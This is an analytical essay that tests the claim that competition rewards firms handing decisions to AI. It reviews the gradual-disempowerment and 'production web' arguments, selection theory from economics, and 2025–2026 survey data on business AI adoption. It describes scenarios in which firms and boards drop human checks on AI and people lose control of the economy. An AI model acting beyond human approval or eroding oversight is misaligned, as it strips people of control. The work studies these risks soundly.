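# Business Adoption of AI as Evidence that Markets Favour AI-Reliant Firms

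## The claim that competition rewards firms that hand decisions to AI

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from drafting emails and writing software to screening job applicants and trading securities. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that competition will push this much further, because firms that hand more work and decisions to AI will take business from firms that keep people in charge. They expect that people will end up steering very little of the economy, though nobody chose that result. Evidence about how businesses use AI should bear on this claim, but counts of how many firms use it cannot settle the question, because firms can adopt AI without benefiting from it, or all benefit equally and take no business from each other. The claim holds only if sales, workers or capital shift towards the firms that rely on AI most, or if the threat of such a shift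 forces other firms to copy them.

### The argument step by step

According to the argument, AI systems become cheaper than staff, and then better, at a growing range of tasks. Some of these tasks are decisions, such as which supplier to use, whom to hire and where to invest. A firm that lets AI make these decisions has lower costs, acts faster or decides better than a rival that pays people to make them. The rival then copies the practice or loses customers.

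Human oversight shrinks by the same logic. Paying a person to check each decision is expensive and slow. If the checks rarely find an error, they look wasteful, and a manager under pressure drops them. In this account, each manager is only trying to remove a delay, and none intends to give up control of the company or the economy. A manager who foresees the outcome gains little by being the only one to keep the checks, because competitors take the business.

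Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. AI might become cheaper than staff but still need supervision. Delegation might save every firm the same amount, lowering prices without giving any firm an advantage. Oversight might cost less than the errors it catches. Competitive selection means that a practice becomes more common because firms that have it grow or survive more than firms that lack it. This happens only if the cautious firm loses ground to the others. If it copies them instead, the practice spreads by imitation and every firm may survive.

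### Where the claim appears

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published a forerunner of this argument in March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine causes it. In one group of stories, the companies closest to full automation negotiate and deliver fastest, trade increasingly with each other, and come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. In the discussion that followed, Critch described how boards would give up oversight. A company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive, but finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without meetings. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement that would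 let them all stop.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, mainly discusses Darwinian selection among AI systems. Firms copy some systems more than others, and he expects the most copied ones to spread at the expense of people. Competition among firms is a premise of his argument because it drives the copying. In the story he uses to illustrate it, staff check AI output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks to save effort. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. Such open-ended tasks lead firms to give AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted" if AI is highly skilled at the work.

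Hendrycks labels that story fictional, speculative and far from certain. The executive summary at the end of the paper omits these qualifications. He compares a firm that holds back from AI to "a modern clothing company that insisted on using only manual looms", which rivals with industrial looms would easily beat. Firms that hand more tasks to AI, he writes, will do better than those "still using human labor at any stage". Taken literally, this means a firm loses by keeping people at any point in its process, a much stronger claim than that AI is useful.

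*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also uses the loom comparison, arguing that companies which choose not to adopt AI would probably lose out, just as a clothing company with manual looms could not keep up with one that had industrial looms. The losing firm in this comparison uses no AI at all. An accompanying story about an "autonomous economy" goes further, with some companies automating whole departments and others feeling compelled to follow. It mostly describes firms imitating their rivals under threat, and gives no figure for how many fail along the way.

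Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the version of this claim that deals most directly with decisions. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource allocation. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then probably be "at a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Both kinds of company may use AI heavily, but they differ in whether a person still has to approve what it does.

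Kulveit and colleagues add three pressures. Firms can copy AI systems cheaply and run them without rest, so investors have reason to move capital towards firms that depend on them. Firms that employ people must make payroll contributions, pay minimum wages and follow safety rules, none of which apply to AI. Once firms expect to automate a task, they also stop training people for it, which makes automation more likely. The point about investors is a prediction of reallocation (the movement of sales, workers or capital from some firms to others), which market data could in principle confirm or contradict.

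*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, also argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors who do. Replacing human managers, it says, comes to seem inevitable because any other course brings immediate economic disadvantage.

### What evidence the texts cite

Hendrycks's 2023 paper lists 87 references, none of which is a survey of business AI use or a study of productivity in firms. To argue that competition rewards firms that hand decisions to AI, he relies on the loom comparison, a general argument that Darwinian logic applies outside biology, and a figure whose caption presents automation as an indicator that natural selection favours AI over humans. In that caption he assumes much of what he has to show, because a firm can automate a task without gaining on its rivals.

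The paper's one notable business statistic is that worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021. Hendrycks uses it to argue that governments oversee the industry too little. It doesn't show whether the firms that spent more grew more. His fullest example of selection in a market concerns web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and Google's Chrome spread. Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example illustrates well how a market selects among products, but it is poor evidence of selection among firms because Microsoft survived by copying.

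Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for their sentence about looms. Near it, they quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers, and they cite work on AI's growing part in research. Their section on corporate competition includes real cases: the Ford Pinto, which Ford developed in only 25 months and sold with a dangerous fuel tank; the Boeing crashes that killed 346 people; and the gas leak at Bhopal. These cases support the view that competitive pressure can lead companies to neglect safety. None involves a careful firm that lost its market to a careless one, and a jury found Ford liable. The paper's clearest example of firms leaving decisions to software is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified an ordinary market movement and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. They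 use it to warn about automated warfare and do not examine whether the firms that traded this way had outgrown those that did not.

In the passage on competitive pressure, Kulveit and colleagues cite two business books, *Prediction Machines*, by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, and *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, by Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson. Both are cited for the prediction that AI will make better decisions. The next sentence, on the disadvantage of firms that keep strict oversight, has no citation. Elsewhere they cite a review of the ethics of AI in recruitment as an example of delegated business decisions, and mention product recommendation, trading and logistics without a source. They also say that people still guide most economic activity, and that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. So they do not present the transition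 as already visible in the data, and they call for measurements that include the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises.

This step of the original argument is a prediction based on economic reasoning and analogy, not on survey figures about AI use. It could still be right, because any forecast about systems more capable than today's has to go beyond the available evidence. But anyone who cites those figures in support has to show that using AI gives firms a competitive advantage.

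### Using AI and letting it decide

Whether business adoption of AI supports this claim depends largely on the difference between adoption and delegation. A firm adopts AI when it uses it in any part of its business, however little. It delegates when it lets an AI system make or carry out a decision without a person approving each case. A law office where one clerk summarises documents with a chatbot has adopted AI but delegated nothing. A retailer whose AI software sets every price overnight has done both. Both firms would answer yes to a survey question about whether they use AI.

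Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to a request, and the person who made the request usually decides what to do with the result. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. For example, it may look up a customer's record, write a reply, send it and issue a refund. Most current agents contain a generative model, so the same product can be used in either way. Hendrycks and colleagues base their forecast on agents, and say that AI able to automate human labour is no longer merely a tool. Agents make delegation easier, but a firm can still require approval before an agent spends money. Firms also delegated decisions to ordinary software, such as trading programs, long before generative AI existed.

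Some companies distinguish in their own documents between AI that assists human decisions and AI that acts without approval. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which gathers what the world's largest companies have published about AI risks, quotes a Salesforce report warning that its system could send emails that a sales manager has not reviewed or approved. It also quotes Palantir as saying that AI is most effective when it assists human decisions and does not replace them. If Palantir is right, handing decisions to AI does not make firms more effective, and the competitive argument fails. But Palantir sells AI that assists human decisions and offers the remark as a statement of principle, so it carries little weight as evidence. The Salesforce warning shows that the company considers unapproved action a realistic possibility, but not how often it happens or whether it is profitable.

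The spread of delegation also does not prove that delegation benefits firms. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a paper on AI as adviser, coach or delegate in negotiations, concludes from earlier experiments that adoption is not a reliable sign of effectiveness, because people weigh the quality of the outcome against mental effort and their sense of control. They may also abandon a useful system after seeing it make small errors.

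*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows how the opposite mistake can arise inside a firm. AI is "jagged" when it does well at some tasks and badly at others that look similar. In the model, a worker either puts in the effort to do a task or passes it to the AI. Let *c* be the value to the worker of avoiding that effort, and *V* the change in expected value to the firm when the AI does the task. The firm gains from delegation only if *V* is above zero, but the worker also saves effort and so delegates whenever *V* + *c* is above zero. The worker therefore delegates at the firm's expense whenever *V* is between −*c* and zero.

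This argument is theoretical and leaves out the contracts and monitoring a firm might use to correct the problem, but it does give a reason why delegation could become common in firms that gain no advantage from it. The paper also describes what may happen next, with managers ordering staff to use AI after seeing strong test results, staff overusing it, errors following, and informal norms then restricting it to safe tasks. In Hendrycks's story, by contrast, firms stop checking after a long run without errors. Which sequence is more typical probably depends on how reliable the system is at the tasks a firm gives it.

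### The 2026 critique and the replies to it

Jedlička (2026) raises a broader, sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe and takes Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main examples. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. In his reading, their scenarios include feedback that reinforces the trend but none that slows it, and people only watch as they lose control of institutions. He argues that people have historically changed the course of new technologies by interpreting them, organising around them and fighting over them.

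Several of his mechanisms apply to competition between firms. Unions can bargain over the use of AI, as screenwriters in the United States did in 2023. Laws differ between the European Union, China and the United States, so keeping human oversight may put a firm at a disadvantage in one place and be a legal requirement in another. He also points to lock-in, where a practice persists because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, and often not because it is technically superior. If AI spreads this way, its prevalence is not evidence that the firms using it were better competitors.

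Jedlička offers no data on firms, and he treats his historical cases as aids to thought. One of these cases, the Luddites, weakens his argument. He cites these English textile workers, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as proof that people resist, but he grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Hendrycks's comparison draws on the same industry, where the hand-loom weavers eventually lost their trade. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that some paths may end in disempowerment, though he thinks the scenarios make the process too smooth.

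A defender can answer part of the critique from the text of *Gradual Disempowerment* itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss forces that could slow the process, such as rules that require human oversight, taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They doubt that these will last, because firms have a stronger incentive to get round a rule the more value it sacrifices, and companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying. They are not reassured by differences between countries either, because countries that hold back might fall behind economically, and the most powerful economies would then be those where people have least control. On this view, the legal differences Jedlička describes shift the competition from firms to states.

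This is a fair reply to the charge that they ignore resistance, but it relies on the premise in dispute. Rules on oversight become hard to sustain only if a firm gains a lot by escaping them. A modest fine or a cautious insurer could be enough to keep a human check in place if it costs one per cent of revenue and prevents an occasional disaster, but probably not if it halves the speed of the business. Neither side estimates how much firms would gain by escaping the rules.

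A defender might add that the claim is about future AI, which will make better decisions than people do. Weak results from today's systems cannot refute that long-run forecast, but rapid adoption of them cannot confirm it either, unless firms that delegate more decisions to AI are already gaining on firms that delegate less.

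## What selection among firms is and how it is measured

If firms gained on their rivals because they delegated more to AI, that would be competitive selection. Economists borrowed the idea from biology, where its conditions are easiest to state.

### Three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ in some trait (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and members with different versions of the trait spread at different rates (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to AI systems.

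In the claim about competition, the population is the firms in a market, and the trait is how much they delegate to AI. There is little variation if every firm buys the same software from the same few suppliers and sets it up the same way. Retention means that an airline that lets software set its fares this year will probably do so next year, and will also use it on new routes. If each new manager decides anew whether to use the software, an airline's growth does not spread the practice. Differential fitness is the condition in dispute. Firms have no offspring, so economists usually measure their fitness by growth in sales or employment, and a firm that closes has a fitness of zero.

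### How the idea developed in economics

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) is an early and influential account of selection among firms. Alchian argued that economists can predict what an industry will do even when managers cannot know which action will earn the most, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road. If the petrol is then moved to another road, traffic appears there instead, although no driver has changed route.

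Surveys can therefore miss selection among firms. Alchian pointed out that when wages rise, firms that already use less labour per machine gain a cost advantage. More of them survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour, even if every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Similarly, selection could strongly favour delegation to AI even if no firm in a survey reported delegating more than last year.

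Alchian argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also thought luck played a large part. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival therefore proves little about its skill unless we know how many firms started out. The same is true of a handful of thriving AI-reliant firms if nobody has counted the ones that tried the same thing and failed.

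Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on method, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if habit or chance drives their decisions, because firms that happen to act like profit maximisers prosper and expand while the others lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an overview of this literature, calls Alchian's version much milder, because Alchian expected selection to favour firms that were better than their rivals, while Friedman expected it to favour the best possible behaviour. The argument about AI is closer to Friedman's, since it moves directly from the premise that delegation will be more profitable to the prediction that firms which delegate will prevail.

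The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's reasoning in his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), by building simple models of an industry and checking whether selection would produce profit-maximising behaviour. He recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes the dissertation as an attempt to identify when markets could select maximisers at all. Chance is the plainest difficulty. A firm that makes the profitable decision by luck one year has no tendency to repeat it the next. Because the behaviour is not retained, the firm's growth does not spread it.

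Winter and Richard Nelson attributed retention to routines in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Routines are settled ways of producing, pricing or hiring that persist until the firm searches for something better. A rule that lets software approve every refund below $50 would be a routine, and a firm could carry it into each new branch. Winter traces the idea of routines partly to researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, who had found that large companies set prices and output by standard procedures and local negotiation rather than by calculating the best option each time. In Nelson and Winter's theory, profitable firms tend to drive others out of business.

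Nelson and Winter also saw that the most profitable rule may change with market conditions. A pricing program that earns a lot against slow rivals may earn little once they all run similar programs. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, later worked out when the selection argument holds. In their basic model, firms pay for inputs out of retained earnings, and a profit-maximising firm drives out a rival with an equally patient owner if it consistently earns a higher return on investment. The result weakens when they add a capital market. Investors with wrong beliefs about which firms are profitable can keep weak firms in business by continuing to fund them, and these investors do not necessarily run out of money and in some cases grow richer. Investors could make the same mistake about AI, so a flow of capital to AI-reliant firms, which Kulveit and colleagues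 predict, would not by itself show that those firms are better at what they do.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. To apply it to AI use, let *z* be 1 for a firm that relies on AI and 0 for a firm that does not. Let *w* be a firm's relative growth, meaning its size at the end divided by its size at the start, divided by the same ratio for the whole market. Then

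Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here z̄ is the size-weighted average of *z*, which is the share of all business that AI-reliant firms do. Δ means change over the period, Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both weighted by starting size. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the other part the transmission term. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes selection as the change caused by parents having different numbers of offspring, and transmission as the change caused by offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. Among firms, the selection term is positive when AI-reliant firms grow faster than the rest. The transmission term is positive when firms that did not rely on AI at the start do so by the end.

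In a hypothetical market of 100 equally sized firms, 20 rely on AI. In case A, 20 more firms adopt it and no firm changes size. Every firm has *w* = 1, so the covariance is zero. A fifth of the market has switched from 0 to 1, so the transmission term is 0.20.

In case B, no firm switches. The 20 AI-reliant firms double in size and the other 80 shrink by a quarter, so the market stays the same size (40 + 60 = 100). The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two averages, or 0.20 × 2 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. The transmission term is zero because no firm has changed its practice. *The Price Equation Program* gives the general result that the covariance accounts for the whole change when the members of a population keep their traits.

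In a variant of case B, 20 of the 80 other firms close and the remaining 60 keep their size, but each group of firms ends with the same amount of business as in case B.

| | Selection term | Transmission term | Size-weighted rate | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: 20 more firms adopt | 0 | 0.20 | 20% → 40% | 20% → 40% |
| Case B: adopters double, the others shrink | 0.20 | 0 | 20% → 40% | 20% → 20% |
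| Variant of B: adopters double, 20 others close | 0.20 | 0 | 20% → 40% | 20% → 25% |

A rise in the size-weighted rate from 20 to 40 per cent is not enough to establish whether firms are copying each other's use of AI or AI-reliant firms are outcompeting their rivals. The share of firms using AI is also ambiguous on its own. In the variant of case B, it rises because some firms without AI have left the market, even though no firm has newly adopted it.

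A widening gap between the employment-weighted rate (the share of workers employed at adopting firms) and the share of firms that have adopted AI is only weak evidence of selection. The gap widens in case B, where the first rate rises and the second doesn't change, but it can also widen when large firms adopt new technology first, as they often do. If ten large companies with 20 per cent of all workers in a market of 100 firms adopt AI in the same year, the employment-weighted rate rises by 20 points and the share of firms by only ten, even though no company has grown at another's expense. To detect selection, researchers have to follow the same firms over time and record both their size and their use of AI.

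Even a positive selection term does not show that AI caused firms to grow. According to *Price's equation made clear*, any selection can be expressed as a covariance, but a covariance can also arise without selection. The 20 firms in case B might have doubled because they had better managers, or because their region boomed. In biology, a useless or harmful trait can spread because the organisms that have it also have a useful one, which is called "hitchhiking". AI use could spread alongside good management in the same way. Selection is also harder to measure than the example suggests, because real firms operate in several markets, while current methods follow a single characteristic in a single environment, as Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe observe in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*.

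### Splitting up productivity growth

Economists more often track productivity than a particular practice. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, gave a widely used way to divide the growth of an industry's average productivity into five components. Let *s* be a firm's share of the industry and *p* its productivity, with 0 for the start of the period and 1 for the end, and let P₀ be the industry's average productivity at the start. The growth in the average is the sum of these components:

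| Component | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Within firms | Σ s₀Δp, over continuing firms | Firms become more productive at their old size |
| Between firms | Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs, over continuing firms | Firms that were already more productive than average gain share |
| Cross term | Σ ΔsΔp, over continuing firms | Firms gain share while becoming more productive |
| Entry | Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀), over new firms | New firms are more productive than the old average |
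| Exit | −Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀), over closed firms | Firms less productive than average close |

The two cases above also differ on this measure. Suppose AI-reliant firms produce 120 units per worker and the others 100, and the average starts at 104. In case A, adoption lifts 20 firms from 100 to 120, which raises the average to 108, and the whole four-point rise counts as within-firm. In case B, output per worker stays the same inside every firm, but the average also rises to 108. The between-firm component is 16 × 0.20 + (−4) × (−0.20) = 4, which accounts for the whole rise.

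The cross term contains much of what the argument about AI predicts. If a firm delegates more to AI, becomes more productive and then takes customers from its rivals, a large part of that gain appears there. The between-firm component uses productivity at the start of the period, before the firm improved, so a study that treats only that component as evidence of selection would miss most of the gain.

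Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed about 48 per cent of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 to improvement within plants, 34 per cent to the cross term, and 26 per cent to entry and exit together. The between-plant component was slightly negative, at about −8 per cent. Shifts of business between plants can therefore matter a great deal over a decade, though the result depends on the years and the industry. This accounting does not show why any plant grew, and researchers cannot use it to link the growth to AI unless they also know which firms delegated and when.

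### Sorting and difference-in-differences

Firms that adopt AI were often larger, better run or faster growing than other firms before they adopted it. This pattern, called sorting, can make a useless technology look profitable. If well-run firms buy more software of every kind, their profits will be higher than other firms' even if the software does nothing.

Difference-in-differences is a common way to reduce this problem. It compares the change at adopting firms with the change at similar firms that did not adopt:

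effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose sales per worker rise from $200,000 to $230,000 at firms that adopt AI and from $180,000 to $200,000 at firms that don't. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is $10,000, which is the adopters' $30,000 gain minus the other firms' $20,000 gain. Comparing adopters before and after adoption would give $30,000, because it doesn't subtract the other firms' gain. Comparing the two groups only at the end would also give $30,000, because it doesn't subtract the $20,000 gap that existed before adoption.

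The method removes any fixed gap between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without AI. If adopters were already pulling ahead by $10,000 in every such period, the whole estimate in the example would come from sorting. Researchers therefore check whether the groups grew in parallel before adoption. Parallel growth makes the estimate more credible, but a new chief executive may bring in AI and reorganise the warehouses in the same year, which earlier sales figures would not reveal. Assigning the technology to firms at random solves this part of the problem.

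Competition also makes the estimate harder to interpret. In case B, adopters grow by 100 per cent and the other firms shrink by 25 per cent, so the estimate is 125 percentage points, more than the adopters grew. The other firms no longer show what would have happened without AI, because they lost customers to firms that had it. This is an error in a study of how much AI raises output, but the lost customers are evidence of selection. A study of selection therefore has to report each group's growth as well as the difference between them.

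### How weak selection can be

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry. Chad Syverson (2011) reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* and found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Some of that gap must be measurement error or differences in price. Syverson also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive. So selection does operate, but slowly enough for plants with very different productivity to stay in business at the same time.

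In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices, such as how a firm sets targets and whether it promotes people for performance. Firms with better scores were more productive and more profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Yet a long tail of firms were very badly managed. Weak competition and the practice of passing control of family firms to the eldest son together accounted for about half of that tail.

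These findings weaken the claim that a firm must delegate to AI or go out of business. If a plant can stay open while producing half as much as another from the same inputs, a firm can probably also afford to pay some people to check what its AI does. How long it can do so depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose AI-reliant firms start with 20 per cent of a market and no firm switches groups. They would need about 70 years to reach half the market if they grew 2 per cent a year faster than the others, and between 14 and 15 years if they grew 10 per cent faster. Defenders of the claim can reply that AI will eventually bring a far larger advantage than good management does, and new technology has sometimes displaced established producers, as minimills did in American steel. But they would need evidence of how large the advantage is, because showing that it is positive would not be enough.

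Selection can also favour the wrong firms for a time. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which weaker strategies persist because they gained a foothold early, and others in which size protects large firms that are weak competitors. In a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens, very good performance over a long period can owe more to persistent luck than to skill, so selection works against the most skilled firms. Recessions may distort selection too. Kiyohiko Nishimura, Takanobu Nakajima and Kozo Kiyota studied Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998 and found that some efficient firms went out of business during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 while inefficient ones survived (cited in Organizations and Markets, *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, 2007).

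### Imitation under threat

Competition could still drive firms to delegate work to AI even if selection among them is weak. Managers who fear losing customers may copy a faster rival long before their own firms are in danger, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' story of an autonomous economy. Few firms would then fail and market shares would hardly move, so the weak selection that Syverson and others observe is not evidence against this version of the claim.

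This reply is reasonable. If it is right, delegation would spread with little business moving between firms, so almost all the change would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation. It would spread fastest where customers can easily switch supplier, and a firm would tend to adopt soon after a close competitor did. Early adopters would earn extra profits until others caught up. Most importantly, firms that had not adopted would lose sales or profits until they did.

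Losses among firms that do not adopt AI distinguish a real competitive threat from fashion. Alchian gave several reasons why firms copy each other without knowing whether a practice works. Managers cannot tell in advance which action is best, so they imitate what successful firms have in common. Copying also relieves them of responsibility, because people forgive a conventional mistake more readily than a failed innovation. If delegation to AI spreads mainly through imitation, adoption may rise as fast and cluster among rivals as closely as it would under a real threat, but a firm that stays out will do about as well as the rest.

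The evidence for a threat may also disappear as the threat takes effect. Once every firm in a market has copied the leader, no cautious firms remain for comparison. Researchers then have to look at the early years, or find firms that could not delegate to AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a union agreement or a law that applies on only one side of a border. Managers' accounts are weaker evidence, because a manager who says competitors forced the firm to adopt AI is reporting a belief about what would have happened otherwise, and that belief may be wrong.

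### Five tests

The claim that competition favours firms that hand decisions to AI therefore depends on five findings, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Firms in the same market differ in how many decisions they let AI make without approval, and the differences persist from year to year.
2. Delegation causes better results, such as lower costs or higher profits, and sorting does not explain them. Gains from AI that only assists staff are indirect evidence.
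3. The advantage lasts. If rivals can buy the same system within months, imitation may remove the first firm's lead before it has grown much, and customers may keep most of the benefit through lower prices.
4. Business moves to the firms that delegate more. Sales are the best measure of this and investment the weakest, since investors can be wrong about which firms are profitable.
5. Firms that delegate less shrink or close. In a growing market they can lose share and still expand, which is a much milder fate than the one the argument predicts. Where the pressure works through imitation, the firms to examine are those that held out, and their sales and profits should fall before they give in.

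## Surveys of how many firms use AI, and for what

Any test for selection requires knowing how much firms differ in their use of AI, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys, whose results vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. It uses data from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 69 per cent, based on a survey of executives in four countries during the same months. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88 per cent of organisations for 2025.

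### Why the estimates differ

Recent estimates of business adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, according to Yotzov and colleagues. This is partly because the estimates cover different years. The lowest they list, 3 and 5 per cent of American firms, are from 2019 and early 2024. But estimates for the same date also differ. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 per cent.

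Estimates for Britain vary similarly. A government survey in early 2026 found that 32 per cent of businesses used AI. The Office for National Statistics gives 35 per cent for those with ten or more employees, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey that found 54 per cent, and the British part of *Firm Data on AI* found 71 per cent.

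| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | American businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Share of firms | 18% |
| The same | The same | The same | Share of workers employed at adopting firms | 32% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any current use of a listed AI technology | Mostly share of workers employed at adopting firms | 69% (US: 78%) |
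| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | AI in at least one business function | Share of responding organisations | 88% |

Firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce, and they use AI more than small firms do. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 per cent. Allen thinks differences like this, in the firms surveyed and in what is counted, are probably the biggest reason the results disagree. They can't be the whole reason, because the American part of *Firm Data on AI* gives a rate of 78 per cent, 46 points above the Census rate, for the same country and months and with the same weighting by employment.

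The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of that gap. The executives tick the technologies their business currently uses from a list that includes text generation, image creation, machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The Census Bureau asks for a yes or no on whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. A company that made a brochure with an image generator in September might well tick image creation in November and still answer no to the Census Bureau.

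Executives may also know more than the people who fill in the Census form, 10 or 11 per cent of whom say they do not know whether their business uses AI. But even if all of those businesses used it, the unweighted rate would be below 30 per cent. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas a few years ago security worries gave people a reason not to disclose it.

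Each survey's results also depend on who responds. Only about 10 per cent of businesses answered the Census questions, though that was still 117,000 businesses. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and the people who answer its AI survey probably work at organisations more interested in AI than most. Its 88 per cent figure is best read as applying to such organisations.

### The Census question and its latest results

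Census figures from before and after 17 November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau changed its question on that date. From September 2023 it had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent to about 10 per cent in two years. It then began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 per cent, a larger rise than in the previous two years. The new wording raised the rate by 159 per cent in manufacturing, compared with 47 per cent in professional services. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question was not about simple tasks like drafting emails. A factory whose office staff wrote letters with a chatbot could therefore truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

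Under the new wording, the share of American firms that report using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census releases by Kent Applied, a small consultancy. The Bureau then changed the question again. Because of an executive order, the form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate barely moved, at 24.2 per cent in the next survey and 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

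Closures of firms without AI could not have produced that rise. For closures alone to lift the rate from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent, more than a third of the firms without AI would have had to close in the eleven months after November 2025. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have come from existing firms that adopted AI and new firms that started with it.

Large firms have adopted AI fastest. The share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October, according to Willison's six-survey averages. Among firms with one to four employees, it was 23.3 per cent. Between December and May, the U.S. Census Bureau found an increase among firms with at least 20 employees and no significant change among smaller ones. The gap between 18 and 32 per cent may therefore reflect early adoption by large firms, as in the earlier example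 of ten large companies, rather than growth at their rivals' expense.

### What firms use AI for

Most adopters use AI in only a small part of the business. The Census Bureau asked about 15 functions, and 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing came first (52 per cent of users), followed by strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent). Firms were least likely to use it in sourcing, production and distribution. Few firms yet use AI in their supply chains, where Kulveit and colleagues expect it to take over decisions.

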